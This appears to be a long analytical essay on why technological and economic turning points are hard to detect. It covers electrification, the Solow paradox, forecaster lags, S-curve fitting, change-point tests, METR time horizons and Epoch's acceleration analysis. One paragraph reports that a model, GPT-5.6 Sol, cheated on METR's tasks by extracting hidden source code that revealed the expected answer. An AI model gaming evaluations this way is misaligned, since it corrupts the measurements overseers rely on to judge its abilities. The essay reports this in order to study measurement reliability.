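The economic historian Paul David examined this delay in his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer". He dated the first central power stations in London and New York to 1881. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, which summarises the paper, only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting at the turn of the century, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. About as much time had passed between the first power stations and 1900 as between the first microprocessor and David's paper.

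The delay came mainly from the buildings. According to History News Network's account of David's work, a steam-powered factory ran its production line from one huge engine. Owners stacked the work on several floors around the engine, and drive belts carried power to the machines, all at the same speed. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the belts and shafts. This arrangement, which engineers called group drive, saved some fuel but changed little else.

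The larger gains came from unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Engineers could put machines wherever the flow of work required, in lighter, single-storey buildings, and workers could stop one machine without stopping the rest. But unit drive needed new buildings, new machines and managers who knew how to use them. Firms had little reason to scrap steam-powered factories that still worked well, so they often waited until the old plant wore out before electrifying.

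American manufacturing productivity growth accelerated markedly after the First World War, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), as firms in many industries adopted a new kind of factory based on the dynamo. These factories saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour. David (1990) estimated that annual total factor productivity growth rose by about 5 percentage points between the 1910s and the 1920s, and attributed roughly half of the increase to the spread of electric motors. Such reorganisation can hold down measured productivity before raising it, a pattern economists now call the productivity J-curve.

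Counting the factories with a motor on every machine could have given observers an earlier sign of the transition than the 1920s productivity figures. Counting homes with electric light would have been less useful, because home lighting did not change how work was organised.

### Computers, Solow and Greenspan

In 1987, after American firms had spent heavily on computers for years, the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists called this puzzle the Solow paradox, and it persisted into the 1990s. The National Research Council's *Organizational Linkages* (1994) reported that several scholars had looked systematically for overall productivity gains from computers and had not found them.

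David argued that firms still had to reorganise around computers, as factory owners had once had to reorganise around motors. Some critics replied that the two technologies had little in common, and David later defended the parallel with further evidence. In 1994 Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, two economists at the Federal Reserve, gave the simpler explanation that computers were only about 2 percent of the capital stock, too little to move the national figures much. The early effects of cotton and steam had been hidden for the same reason. In 2000, after several years of heavy investment, Oliner and Sichel credited information technology with about two-thirds of the productivity speed-up that had since occurred.

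Productivity growth sped up around 1995, and Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, was among the first to act on it. In September 1996 unemployment was only a little above 5 percent, and several of his colleagues wanted to raise interest rates before inflation picked up. Greenspan persuaded them to wait, arguing that productivity was growing faster than the official figures showed. His memoir, *The Age of Turbulence*, gives his reasons. Orders for high-tech equipment had been rising since 1993, which made little sense unless firms were earning good returns on it. Wages were rising and prices were fairly stable, yet profit margins held up, so firms were presumably getting more output from each hour of work. When his staff broke the official data down by sector, the data also showed productivity falling for years in many service industries, which was hard to believe.

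Revised data eventually supported Alan Greenspan's view that U.S. productivity was growing faster than the official figures showed. In January 1997 the official figure for productivity growth in 1996 was 0.7 percent, but two years later it had been revised to 2.5 percent. Unemployment fell to about 4 percent by 2000 without the inflation his colleagues had feared.

Greenspan looked for figures that could not all be true. The method is worth copying, but his success is only one case. Inflation was also low because the dollar was strong and because many workers, as Greenspan stressed, were too worried about their jobs to press for higher pay. He might therefore have made the same decision on weaker evidence of a productivity boom and still looked wise.

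### How long the forecasters took

Most professional economists took several years longer to notice that productivity growth had sped up. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the estimates that forecasters published at the time. In early 1995, the president's Council of Economic Advisers expected productivity to grow by 1.2 percent a year in the long run. In early 1999, about four years after the speed-up began, its estimate was still only 1.3 percent. It rose to 2.0 percent in 2000 and 2.3 percent in 2001. The Congressional Budget Office and a survey of private forecasters also made their largest upward revisions in 2000.

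As the 1996 revision suggests, the forecasters could not have found an acceleration in the data they had before 1999. In late 1999, government statisticians also changed how they measured output, which raised estimated growth for past years.

Economists took a similar time to recognize the productivity slowdown of the 1970s. The Council of Economic Advisers expected productivity growth of 2.8 percent in 1970, then cut its estimate to 2.4 percent in 1974, 2.1 percent in 1977 and 1.5 percent in 1979. Edge and colleagues conclude that economists needed about five years to appreciate the size of the change.

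Edge and colleagues also found a simple rule that reproduces the forecasters' behaviour. Each year, the rule moves the old estimate of the trend 11.5 percent of the way toward the latest productivity growth figure. If the true trend suddenly and permanently rises by one percentage point, the estimate has risen by only about half a point after six years. A forecaster could learn faster by giving each new figure more weight, but would then also react more to every good or bad year. When Edge and colleagues nearly doubled the weight, the estimates fluctuated much more than the published ones. Quicker official revisions would help only to a limited extent. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) find that perceptions of American productivity trends change mostly because of growth in later years rather than revisions to old data.

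### Two false alarms

In March 1964 a group of activists and scholars, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". One of its three revolutions was "cybernation", the combination of computers with automatic machinery. The signatories thought it would give the country almost unlimited productive capacity while requiring less and less human labour. They expected that jobs would no longer distribute enough income, so they wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income as a right.

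High unemployment in the early 1960s came mostly from weak demand, though it was reasonable to suspect automation. Factories were automating, productivity was rising quickly, and unemployment had stayed above 5 percent for several years. After a large tax cut in 1964 and then heavy spending on the Vietnam War, unemployment fell to 3.5 percent by 1969. A national commission on automation concluded in 1966 that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". In the 1970s, when automation should have been well advanced, productivity growth slowed by about half.

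The "new economy" claims of 1999 and 2000 are harder to judge. Enthusiasts said that computers and the internet had raised long-run growth, tamed the business cycle and justified very high share prices. *Dow 36,000*, a 1999 book, predicted that the main American share index would more than triple within a few years. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, and a recession began in 2001. But the claim about productivity was partly right, as official figures for 2002 showed productivity growing by almost 5 percent even after the crash.

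The Congressional Budget Office also raised its estimate of long-run productivity growth, to 2.7 percent in early 2001, but cut it to 2.2 percent a year later. By early 2004 the private forecasters' estimate had reached 2.6 percent, its highest in the decade that Edge and colleagues studied. Economists now date the end of the fast growth to about that year, so the forecasters had caught up with the new trend just as it was ending.

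The computer speed-up is at best a borderline case of a transition, because a transition has to last and the speed-up lasted only about ten years. Some people missed it in 1997, and others wrongly thought in 2000 that it was permanent.

### Successes chosen afterwards

Historians study steam, electricity and computers because they turned out to matter, so the three are a biased sample. In each case, the technology boomed and observers were excited long before national productivity rose. To judge how well such signs predict a transformation, we would also need to know how often they appeared and no transformation followed. Suppose, for illustration, that twenty technologies since 1700 had looked as promising as cotton did in the 1780s, and that three of them went on to transform the economy. The early signs would have been present in all three cases, but only 15 percent of the technologies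 that showed them would have transformed the economy.

The Dutch economy is an earlier example of growth that did not last. By 1700 about a third of the Dutch lived in towns of at least 5,000 people, a larger share than in England a century later. Only about 40 percent of the workforce farmed, incomes were the highest in Europe, and peat supplied cheap heat for industry. Wrigley finds that England in 1800 closely resembled the Netherlands of a century earlier on these measures. Yet Dutch growth stalled in the eighteenth century, while England's continued. Smith's forecast that England's growth would stall was therefore reasonable, given the nearest precedent he had.

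The same bias affects a common argument about AI, that its absence from the productivity figures is no cause for doubt because electricity and computers were also absent at first. They were, but technologies that never amount to much are absent too. The first nuclear power stations opened in the 1950s and a senior American official promised electricity "too cheap to meter", but no productivity boom followed. Flat productivity at an early stage is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

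The measured lags depend on hindsight too. Historians choose a starting date after they know the technology succeeded, and they could often choose a different one. If the age of steam began with Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 instead of Watt's patent of 1769, recognition took 57 years longer. The table below uses conventional dates. For the three technologies, the lag runs from an early invention or installation to general recognition of the economic effect. The lags for the two changes in productivity growth are much shorter because they start from the change itself.

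| Case | Onset | First visible sign | General recognition | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Industrial Revolution, Britain** | 1769, patents for the water frame and Watt's engine | 1780s, steep rise in the cotton trade | Early 1820s, after industry recovered from the post-war slumps | About 55 years |
| **Electrification, United States** | 1882, Pearl Street power station | 1880s, electric light in cities | 1920s, surge in factory productivity | About 40 years |
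| **Computers, United States** | 1971, first commercial microprocessor | 1980s, computers common in offices | About 2000, forecasters raise their productivity estimates | About 30 years |
| **Productivity slowdown, United States** | Early 1970s | 1974, Council of Economic Advisers makes its first cut | Late 1970s | About 5 years |
| **Productivity speed-up, United States** | About 1995 | 1996, high-tech orders and profit margins | About 2000 | About 5 years |

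## Why a turning point is hard to detect while it happens

Forecasters took about five years to recognise the productivity speed-up of 1995 because the first years of a lasting change look much like a few good years in a row, and telling them apart takes more years. Measures of AI progress have a similar problem, and some of the difficulty would remain even with perfect data.

### Why steepness proves nothing

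If a quantity follows the curve A·exp(rt), moving s years along it multiplies every value by exp(rs) and leaves the shape unchanged. Anyone who redraws the chart each year, scaled to fit the latest value, will draw the same picture. Seth's warning about exponential curves follows from this. Feeling that we are at a turning point is no evidence that we are, because people would have had the same feeling at every earlier point.

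Seth told Live Science that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. His argument doesn't quite establish that, because a change in the growth rate would still be visible. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, steady exponential growth is a straight line, and an increase in the growth rate bends the line upwards.

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking blog post from February 2026, looked for an extreme kind of turning point by fitting curves of the form k/(T − t) + c, which reach infinity at date T, to five measures of AI progress. For four of them, the quality of the fit never peaked at a particular date, so the "best" T was the latest one the search allowed. When T is very distant, such a curve is almost a straight line over the range of the data. Only the fifth measure favoured a definite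 date, and it was a count of research papers about "emergent" AI behaviour, which reflects researchers' excitement more than what machines could do.

The choice of scale can also create a bend in a trend or hide one. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures an AI model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, but a burst of growth between 3 and 30 minutes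 need not mean that the underlying ability improved faster.

### Early data do not reveal the ceiling

No exponential growth continues forever, and many growth processes follow an S-curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off. The most common formula is K/(1 + exp(−r(t − t0))), where K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t0 is the midpoint, when absolute growth is fastest. Long before the midpoint, this is almost exactly K·exp(−r·t0)·exp(rt). We can therefore use early data to estimate r and the product K·exp(−r·t0), but not K and t0 separately, because a higher ceiling with a later midpoint can give the same product.

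METR's original study found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the early part of a logistic curve would look the same if its ceiling were ten times higher and its midpoint 23 months later. Even when time horizons reach 10 percent of the ceiling, their growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, so the doubling time has risen from seven months to just under eight. The midpoint is then still about 22 months away. Because model releases are irregular and scores are noisy, hardly anyone would notice the slowdown.

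In principle, three exact measurements would determine all three numbers in the formula. But Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that a real process need not follow that formula. They describe one that grows as a pure exponential until it reaches half its ceiling. Even unlimited, error-free data from before that point would not show where the ceiling is. They also simulated two epidemics in populations with very different immunity and incubation periods. Case numbers matched for about 18 days and then diverged sharply.

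Early fits tend to put the ceiling too low. Sandberg and colleagues find that they usually place the midpoint close to the date of the forecast and the ceiling near twice the current level. Theodore Modis, a forecaster who reckoned that he had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 S-curves, also warns about low ceilings. According to his *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), even when the data cover half the curve, with an error of about 10 percent in each point, the ceiling is uncertain by 20 percent either way at 95 percent confidence. He normally corrects for the bias, yet his forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later.

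Even a visible slowdown can be hard to interpret. By 29 March 2020, two weeks into Spain's first Covid lockdown, growth in cases had begun to slow. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an epidemic model to the figures up to that day. It gave a 26 percent chance that the lockdown would bring cases to a peak, and a 74 percent chance that they would keep growing exponentially, but more slowly. Growth slows at first in both cases. Cases peaked around 18 April, but Spain had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, so the forecast may have been reasonable. The uncertainty persisted when Castro and colleagues used simulated data without any errors, so poor records were not its only cause. A slowdown in AI progress could likewise mean that progress is approaching a ceiling or that it is shifting to slower exponential growth.

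In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani's *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models and put the midpoint, where growth starts to slow, at 6 June 2025, eight months earlier. Their curve fitted the data far more closely than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. They concede that the comparison is unfair. METR fitted the logarithm of the time horizon, while they fitted the horizon itself, which gives the few newest models most of the influence on the curve. They argue that basic language models were levelling off by late 2024, that growth continued because companies had started training models to reason step by step, and that it would flatten without another breakthrough on that scale.

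Ge and colleagues called this a plausible alternative and said that data alone could not rule out either shape. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, from May 2026, says that the next model released after their analysis departed from the fitted curve. The post groups their fit with other slowdowns that forecasters predicted too early, including years of official projections that solar installation was about to level off. One model can't prove that growth is exponential, but Sandberg and colleagues would have predicted this miss.

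The post recommends that people with no understanding of what drives a trend assume it will last about as long again as it already has. Under its version of the rule, a seven-year-old trend has a 2 in 9 chance, or 22 percent, of changing within the next two years, whether by speeding up or slowing down. The rule is crude because the answer depends on when the trend is supposed to have started, and Sandberg and colleagues advise caution with this kind of reasoning. It is probably most useful as a check on people who feel sure that the trend is changing now.

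### How long a real change takes to show

National productivity growth poses a different problem because it varies widely from year to year. Suppose, for illustration, that annual growth has a standard deviation (roughly, its typical distance from the average) of 1.4 percentage points, and that the average then rises permanently by s points. The average over the first n years after the rise has a standard error (its typical error due to chance) of 1.4/√n. A common rule is to treat a rise as real once the new average exceeds the old one by two standard errors. The chance of passing that test reaches one half when s equals two standard errors, or 2.8/√n, which happens after n = (2.8/s)² years. An 80 percent chance takes about twice as long.

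| Lasting rise in annual growth | Years for an even chance of detection | Years for an 80 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5 points** | 31 | 63 |
| **1 point** | 8 | 16 |
| **2 points** | 2 | 4 |
| **3 points** | Under 1 | Just under 2 |

A change in growth that is half as large takes four times as long to detect. If an economy suddenly grew by 30 percent a year, the first annual accounts would leave no doubt, but a transition that began by adding half a percentage point to annual growth could go unconfirmed for a generation. Ordinary-looking productivity figures are therefore strong evidence that explosive growth is not under way, but very weak evidence that the transition has not begun.

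These waiting times are also optimistic, because they assume that economists know the old average exactly, when they have to estimate it from a limited number of earlier years. With 20 years of earlier data, an even chance of detecting a 1-point rise takes about 13 years instead of 8, and with only 10 years it takes 36. Going further back helps only if the old average was stable for that long. Monthly publication would not help much, since the annual figure already averages the months. A less noisy measure would help more, since halving the standard deviation cuts the wait by three-quarters. This is a good reason to look at particular industries or firms where AI's effect should be large compared with the noise.

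The example also assumes that someone named the starting date in advance. Economists call a lasting shift in the average or trend of a series a structural break, and they usually have to search for its date with a change-point test. The test compares the data before and after each possible date and picks the date with the strongest contrast. The strongest of many contrasts will often look large by chance, so the analyst has to require a larger gap, about three standard errors instead of two in common versions of the test. In the example, this raises the wait for an even chance of detecting a 1-point rise from 8 years to almost 18. Analysts also commonly exclude dates in the first and last 15 percent of the series, where one of the two averages would rest on very few observations. In a 40-year series, this means they can't find a break in the latest six years, the period people most want to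 know about.

Other methods test for a break as each new figure arrives. In one of the oldest, the analyst keeps a running total. Each year she takes the latest growth figure, subtracts both the old average and half of the rise she is looking for, and adds the result to the total, which she resets to zero whenever it turns negative. She raises the alarm when the total passes a chosen limit. A lower limit catches a change sooner but produces more false alarms. Under the assumptions of the example, and with a standard approximation, the method takes about 5 years to detect a 1-point rise if she sets the limit to give one false alarm every 20 years on average. If she raises the limit to give only one a century, detection takes between 9 and 10 years. For a 3-point rise, raising the limit in the same way adds less than a year.

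No statistical method removes this trade-off, and where to set the limit depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A historian can wait for near-certainty, but a government that needs years to prepare may prefer an early alarm, even one that is often wrong.

### Official dates and revised figures

Economists take about a year to date the start of a recession, despite decades of practice, an agreed definition and plenty of monthly data. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, does this work. On 1 December 2008, it announced that a recession had begun in December 2007. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 7, 2008*, published a month into that recession, still gave November 2001 as the most recent low point, when an expansion began.

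The evidence was mixed even after a year. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008*, payroll employment had fallen every month since December 2007. But the main measure of gross domestic product (GDP) had risen in the first two quarters of 2008, and the committee said the output estimates gave no clear date for the peak. Its other indicators had peaked at various times between November 2007 and June 2008. In hindsight, the employment figures seem to have been the better guide, but a forecaster early in 2008 would have needed a reason to trust them over GDP.

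Some turning points took longer to identify. *Official BCDC Announcements*, a list of the committee's statements, shows that it waited 15 months to announce that the recession had ended in June 2009, and 20 months to announce the end of the 2001 recession. It announced the start of the 2001 recession sooner, on 26 November 2001, but later decided that the recession had ended that same month. The Washington Times (2008) reported that the committee usually takes 6 to 18 months to declare a recession because it waits until the recession's existence is "not at all in doubt".

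Turning points are hard to detect partly because data get revised, as the Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* (2008) explains. Revisions can be larger than the change economists are looking for. The revision that supported Greenspan's view of 1996 was nearly twice the 1-point rise in the example above. Statisticians have already revised their first estimate of US growth for the third quarter of 2026.

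An AI transition would be harder to date than a recession. The NBER committee has many past recessions to compare with, and a downturn needs to last only "more than a few months" to qualify. A transition has to be lasting, so a committee applying the same standard of proof would probably have to wait years.

### What only the future can settle

In the 1960s the philosopher Arthur Danto argued that even a perfect record of the present would leave out much of what historians want to say. He imagined an Ideal Chronicler, who knows and records every event as it happens. In 1618 the Chronicler could have recorded the Defenestration of Prague, in which rebels threw imperial officials from a castle window. But nobody in 1618 could have known that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody knew how long the war would last. Danto called descriptions that refer to later events narrative sentences.

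"The AI transition began in 2025" is a narrative sentence, because its truth depends partly on what happens in the 2030s. Clark's statement that the singularity has begun also depends on the future if it implies a lasting speed-up. His statement about how much code Anthropic's researchers now produce doesn't depend on the future, so anyone with access to the records could check it today.

A recent philosophy paper, *What did Danto show?*, accepts Danto's reasoning but denies that it applies only to history or matters much in practice. When an animal population splits, biologists likewise can't tell for many generations whether a new species has begun. The paper distinguishes this from cases where the facts were already settled but the observer lacked the right concept. In 1831, for example, Charles Darwin spent hours searching a Welsh valley for fossils without noticing the scored rocks and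 moraines a glacier had left around him. Scientists already know that some questions can't be answered until later and that new concepts may change old conclusions, and they investigate anyway.

That seems right for AI too. Danto's argument rules out certainty that we are at a turning point, but people can still measure whether AI is speeding up research now and estimate how likely the change is to last. Darwin's valley is perhaps the more worrying precedent, because the important sign of an AI transition might already be in plain view, in a category nobody is tracking.

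*Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people recognise historic events at the time, using 1,952,029 cables that American diplomats and officials sent between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of them, about 0.09 percent, for the official record of US foreign policy. To estimate how important each cable had seemed when it was written, the researchers combined 22 pieces of information attached to it, such as its secrecy, its urgency and whether it was meant for the president or secretary of state. They also trained a machine-learning model on the cables from 1973 to 1978, including their text and the historians' choices, as a rough stand-in for Danto's Chronicler.

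They then tested both methods on about 320,000 cables from 1979, of which the historians had chosen 168. The contemporary ratings flagged 770 cables, but only 17 of those were among the 168, so about 98 percent were false alarms. The model flagged 200, of which 27 were among the 168. Both methods did far better than chance, since 770 cables picked at random would probably have included none of the 168, but both missed more than four-fifths of the cables that historians later chose. One that the model ranked very low was an unclassified administrative message about a review of the policy against hiring gay people, which became significant as attitudes changed.

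Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was "substantively correct", though their results contradict the strong claim that nobody can predict anything about historical importance. The historian Matthew Connelly, one of the team, told Scientific American that people have "a kind of narcissism of the present". The study is a good reason to discount the word "historic" when people use it freely, but it is less useful for judging AI. Diplomats marked cables to get them handled properly, not to predict what historians would want, and 83 of the model's 173 false alarms concerned the same subjects as cables that the historians chose. The low success rates are also largely due to the rarity of historic cables, about 1 in 2,000 in the test. Major general-purpose technologies surely prove historic more often than that.

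### Getting used to AI

People can also fail to notice a change because they get used to it. A machine passes the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, if it can pass for a person in a typed conversation. Researchers have said for years that AI systems can do this, but few people treat it as the arrival of machine intelligence. Seth calls the test "a bit of a moving benchmark", because what it takes to convince people changes. Similarly, many people regarded chess as a mark of high intelligence until a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and afterwards it looked more like calculation.

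Raising the bar is sometimes justified. If a machine can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to detect, researchers should replace the test. Seth, for example, thinks the Turing test measures human gullibility. But if people find such a flaw after every success, no achievement can ever count. One way to tell the difference is to check whether critics raised the objection before a machine passed. Critics objected to the Turing test decades before today's chatbots existed, so they didn't invent those objections to dismiss the chatbots' success.

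Altman wrote in his 2025 post that wonders soon become routine. If so, an entire transition could happen without ever feeling like one, which is close to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that there will be no fire alarm for advanced AI. Habituation works against the narcissism that Connelly describes, but the two biases may not cancel out. The same person can call a new model historic the week it is released and think it ordinary six months later.

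After something happens, it is easy to misremember having expected it, and written forecasts give some protection against this. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* discusses predictions for 2026 that its author, who now works at METR, recorded on 14 January, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. By February, the author thought the predictions about software engineering were already "much too conservative".

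## Testing whether AI progress has sped up

When progress exceeds a forecast, the trend may have steepened, or the forecaster may have been too cautious. A better test for a speed-up is to fit several curves to past results up to a chosen date and see which one best predicts the results of models released afterwards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published such a test in April 2026 and found that progress in programming and mathematics had sped up in 2024. It is harder to tell whether progress sped up again in 2026.

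### Two ways to measure ability

A capabilities index combines scores on many tests into one number. Some tests are harder than others and few models have taken all of them, so averaging the raw scores wouldn't work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes how to build an index from mathematics tests. Each model gets an ability θ, and each question gets a difficulty b and a number a for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))). This is 50 percent when the model's ability equals the question's difficulty, and 88 percent when the ability is two units higher and a is 1. Epoch looks for the values of θ, a and b that best match all the recorded answers.

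Epoch's main index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses the same idea across many subjects. Its units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

A time horizon has a more natural unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. METR pays skilled people to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI model on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50 percent horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent. It measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long the model can work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed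 at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Neither scale has equal steps the way the Celsius scale does. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a small increase in a test score can reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse, so a change in how fast scores rise need not mean a change in how fast ability rises. The best response to this limitation is probably to check whether the same change appears on several different measures.

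### Epoch AI's test

Epoch fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. One curve was a single straight line, which means a constant pace. Another used separate lines for reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem step by step before answering, and for all other models. A third was a line that could break at whatever date best fit the data. The other five bend upwards, and the steepest is a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

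More flexible curves nearly always fit past data better. A quadratic curve can never fit worse than a straight line, because it includes the straight line as a special case. Epoch therefore scored each curve on data left out of the fit. For the ECI, it fitted all eight curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the scores of models released in the next six months. Then it added one more model, fitted the curves again, and repeated this to the end of the record. It also dropped models one at a time to check whether the most accurate curve depended on any of them. Companies had begun releasing models more often, which can look like faster progress, but correcting for this did not change the main results.

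On three of the measures, the two-line model predicted best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models had. A single straight line fitted best only on WeirdML, which gives models just five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not focused their training on that kind of work. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a speed-up.

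Around the time reasoning models appeared, companies also began using more computing power to answer each question, and more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from automatic scores. Mathematics and programming suit this training because a computer can check the answers, so the speed-up may be much smaller in work that is hard to check. The test slightly favored the two-line model, because Epoch already knew that reasoning models had done well when it proposed the split.

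If two straight lines are the right description, the pace of AI progress rose once and then held steady. Epoch could not rule out a hyperbola, in which the pace keeps rising as it would in Good's intelligence explosion, because several of the upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines.

### METR's doubling times

METR's time horizons bend at about the same point. The familiar seven-month doubling time comes from Kwa and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). In January 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated the growth rate again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times:

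| Trend measured from | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **2019** | 196 days | 196 days |
| **2023** | 165 days | 131 days |
| **2024** | 109 days | 89 days |

With either set of tasks, a later starting date gives a shorter doubling time, as we would expect if progress had sped up. But changing the tasks also shortened the recent estimates by about a fifth, so the exact pace depends on which tasks METR includes. A doubling time of 89 days means about 17-fold growth in a year, compared with 3.6-fold at the older pace. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the new figures, gave a round estimate of tenfold a year. It offered a best guess that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used so much computing power that companies could no longer scale it up quickly.

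By late 2026 this slowdown had not appeared. On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra recalls that in January she saw only a one-in-five chance that horizons would pass about 40 hours by the end of the year. Still, a doubling time of 3.6 months is no shorter than METR's earlier estimates for the period since 2024. The update therefore supports a lasting speed-up in 2024 but not a second one in 2026.

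Part of the 2024 bend could be an artefact of the easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, because leading models crossed it during 2024. METR estimates a horizon of about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. But growth stayed fast afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, so the horizon doubled about every 3.7 months. The estimates for both Claude models have wide margins of error, but the easy stretch can't explain this later growth because it started from about an hour.

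### When models outgrow the tasks

To find a 50 percent horizon, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. The January set had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the set "nearly saturated". Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

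In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts.

The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. If every human completion time were recorded as twice its true length, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they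 should and change the doubling time.

A more common criticism is that the tasks are unlike real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce, a reading METR itself warns against. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. METR has also found that models do much worse when it judges their work as a whole.

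In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of AI time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark-based estimates extrapolate from ECI scores and are not METR's measurements. Some real requests may also be impossible for anyone to complete, which would lower the internal figures.

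Even a 33-fold gap is little evidence about acceleration by itself. If horizons in real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would be about 18 months behind the benchmark horizons. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. If that continues, the benchmark trend will overstate how fast AI is becoming useful, but the finding rests on only four months of data from one company.

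Judgement seems to be a particular weakness. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from Epoch, which gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of the six, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

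### One jump and its possible explanations

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better than earlier models at long tasks involving software tools. On Anthropic's internal capabilities index, it looked like six months of progress in two. That spring Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, considered four explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*:

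- The jump was chance, or Anthropic was catching up with its rivals.
- Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of computing power, an increase it could not keep repeating. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large.
- The model had learned general skills, such as planning and correcting its own errors, that would make ever longer tasks manageable.
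- AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research.

Todd thought chance and computing power were the most plausible explanations for the jump. He doubted that AI-assisted research was the cause, because he estimated that AI assistance made progress only about 1.2 times as fast, and the jump required a factor of three.

Outside estimates put Mythos roughly on trend on Epoch's index. One of Todd's readers pointed out that the outside estimate was Anthropic's score converted to Epoch's scale, so the two companies' charts agreed about Mythos itself. They seemed to conflict because Anthropic's chart compared Mythos only with Anthropic's own models, while Epoch's compared it with every leading company's. This makes it more likely that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors.

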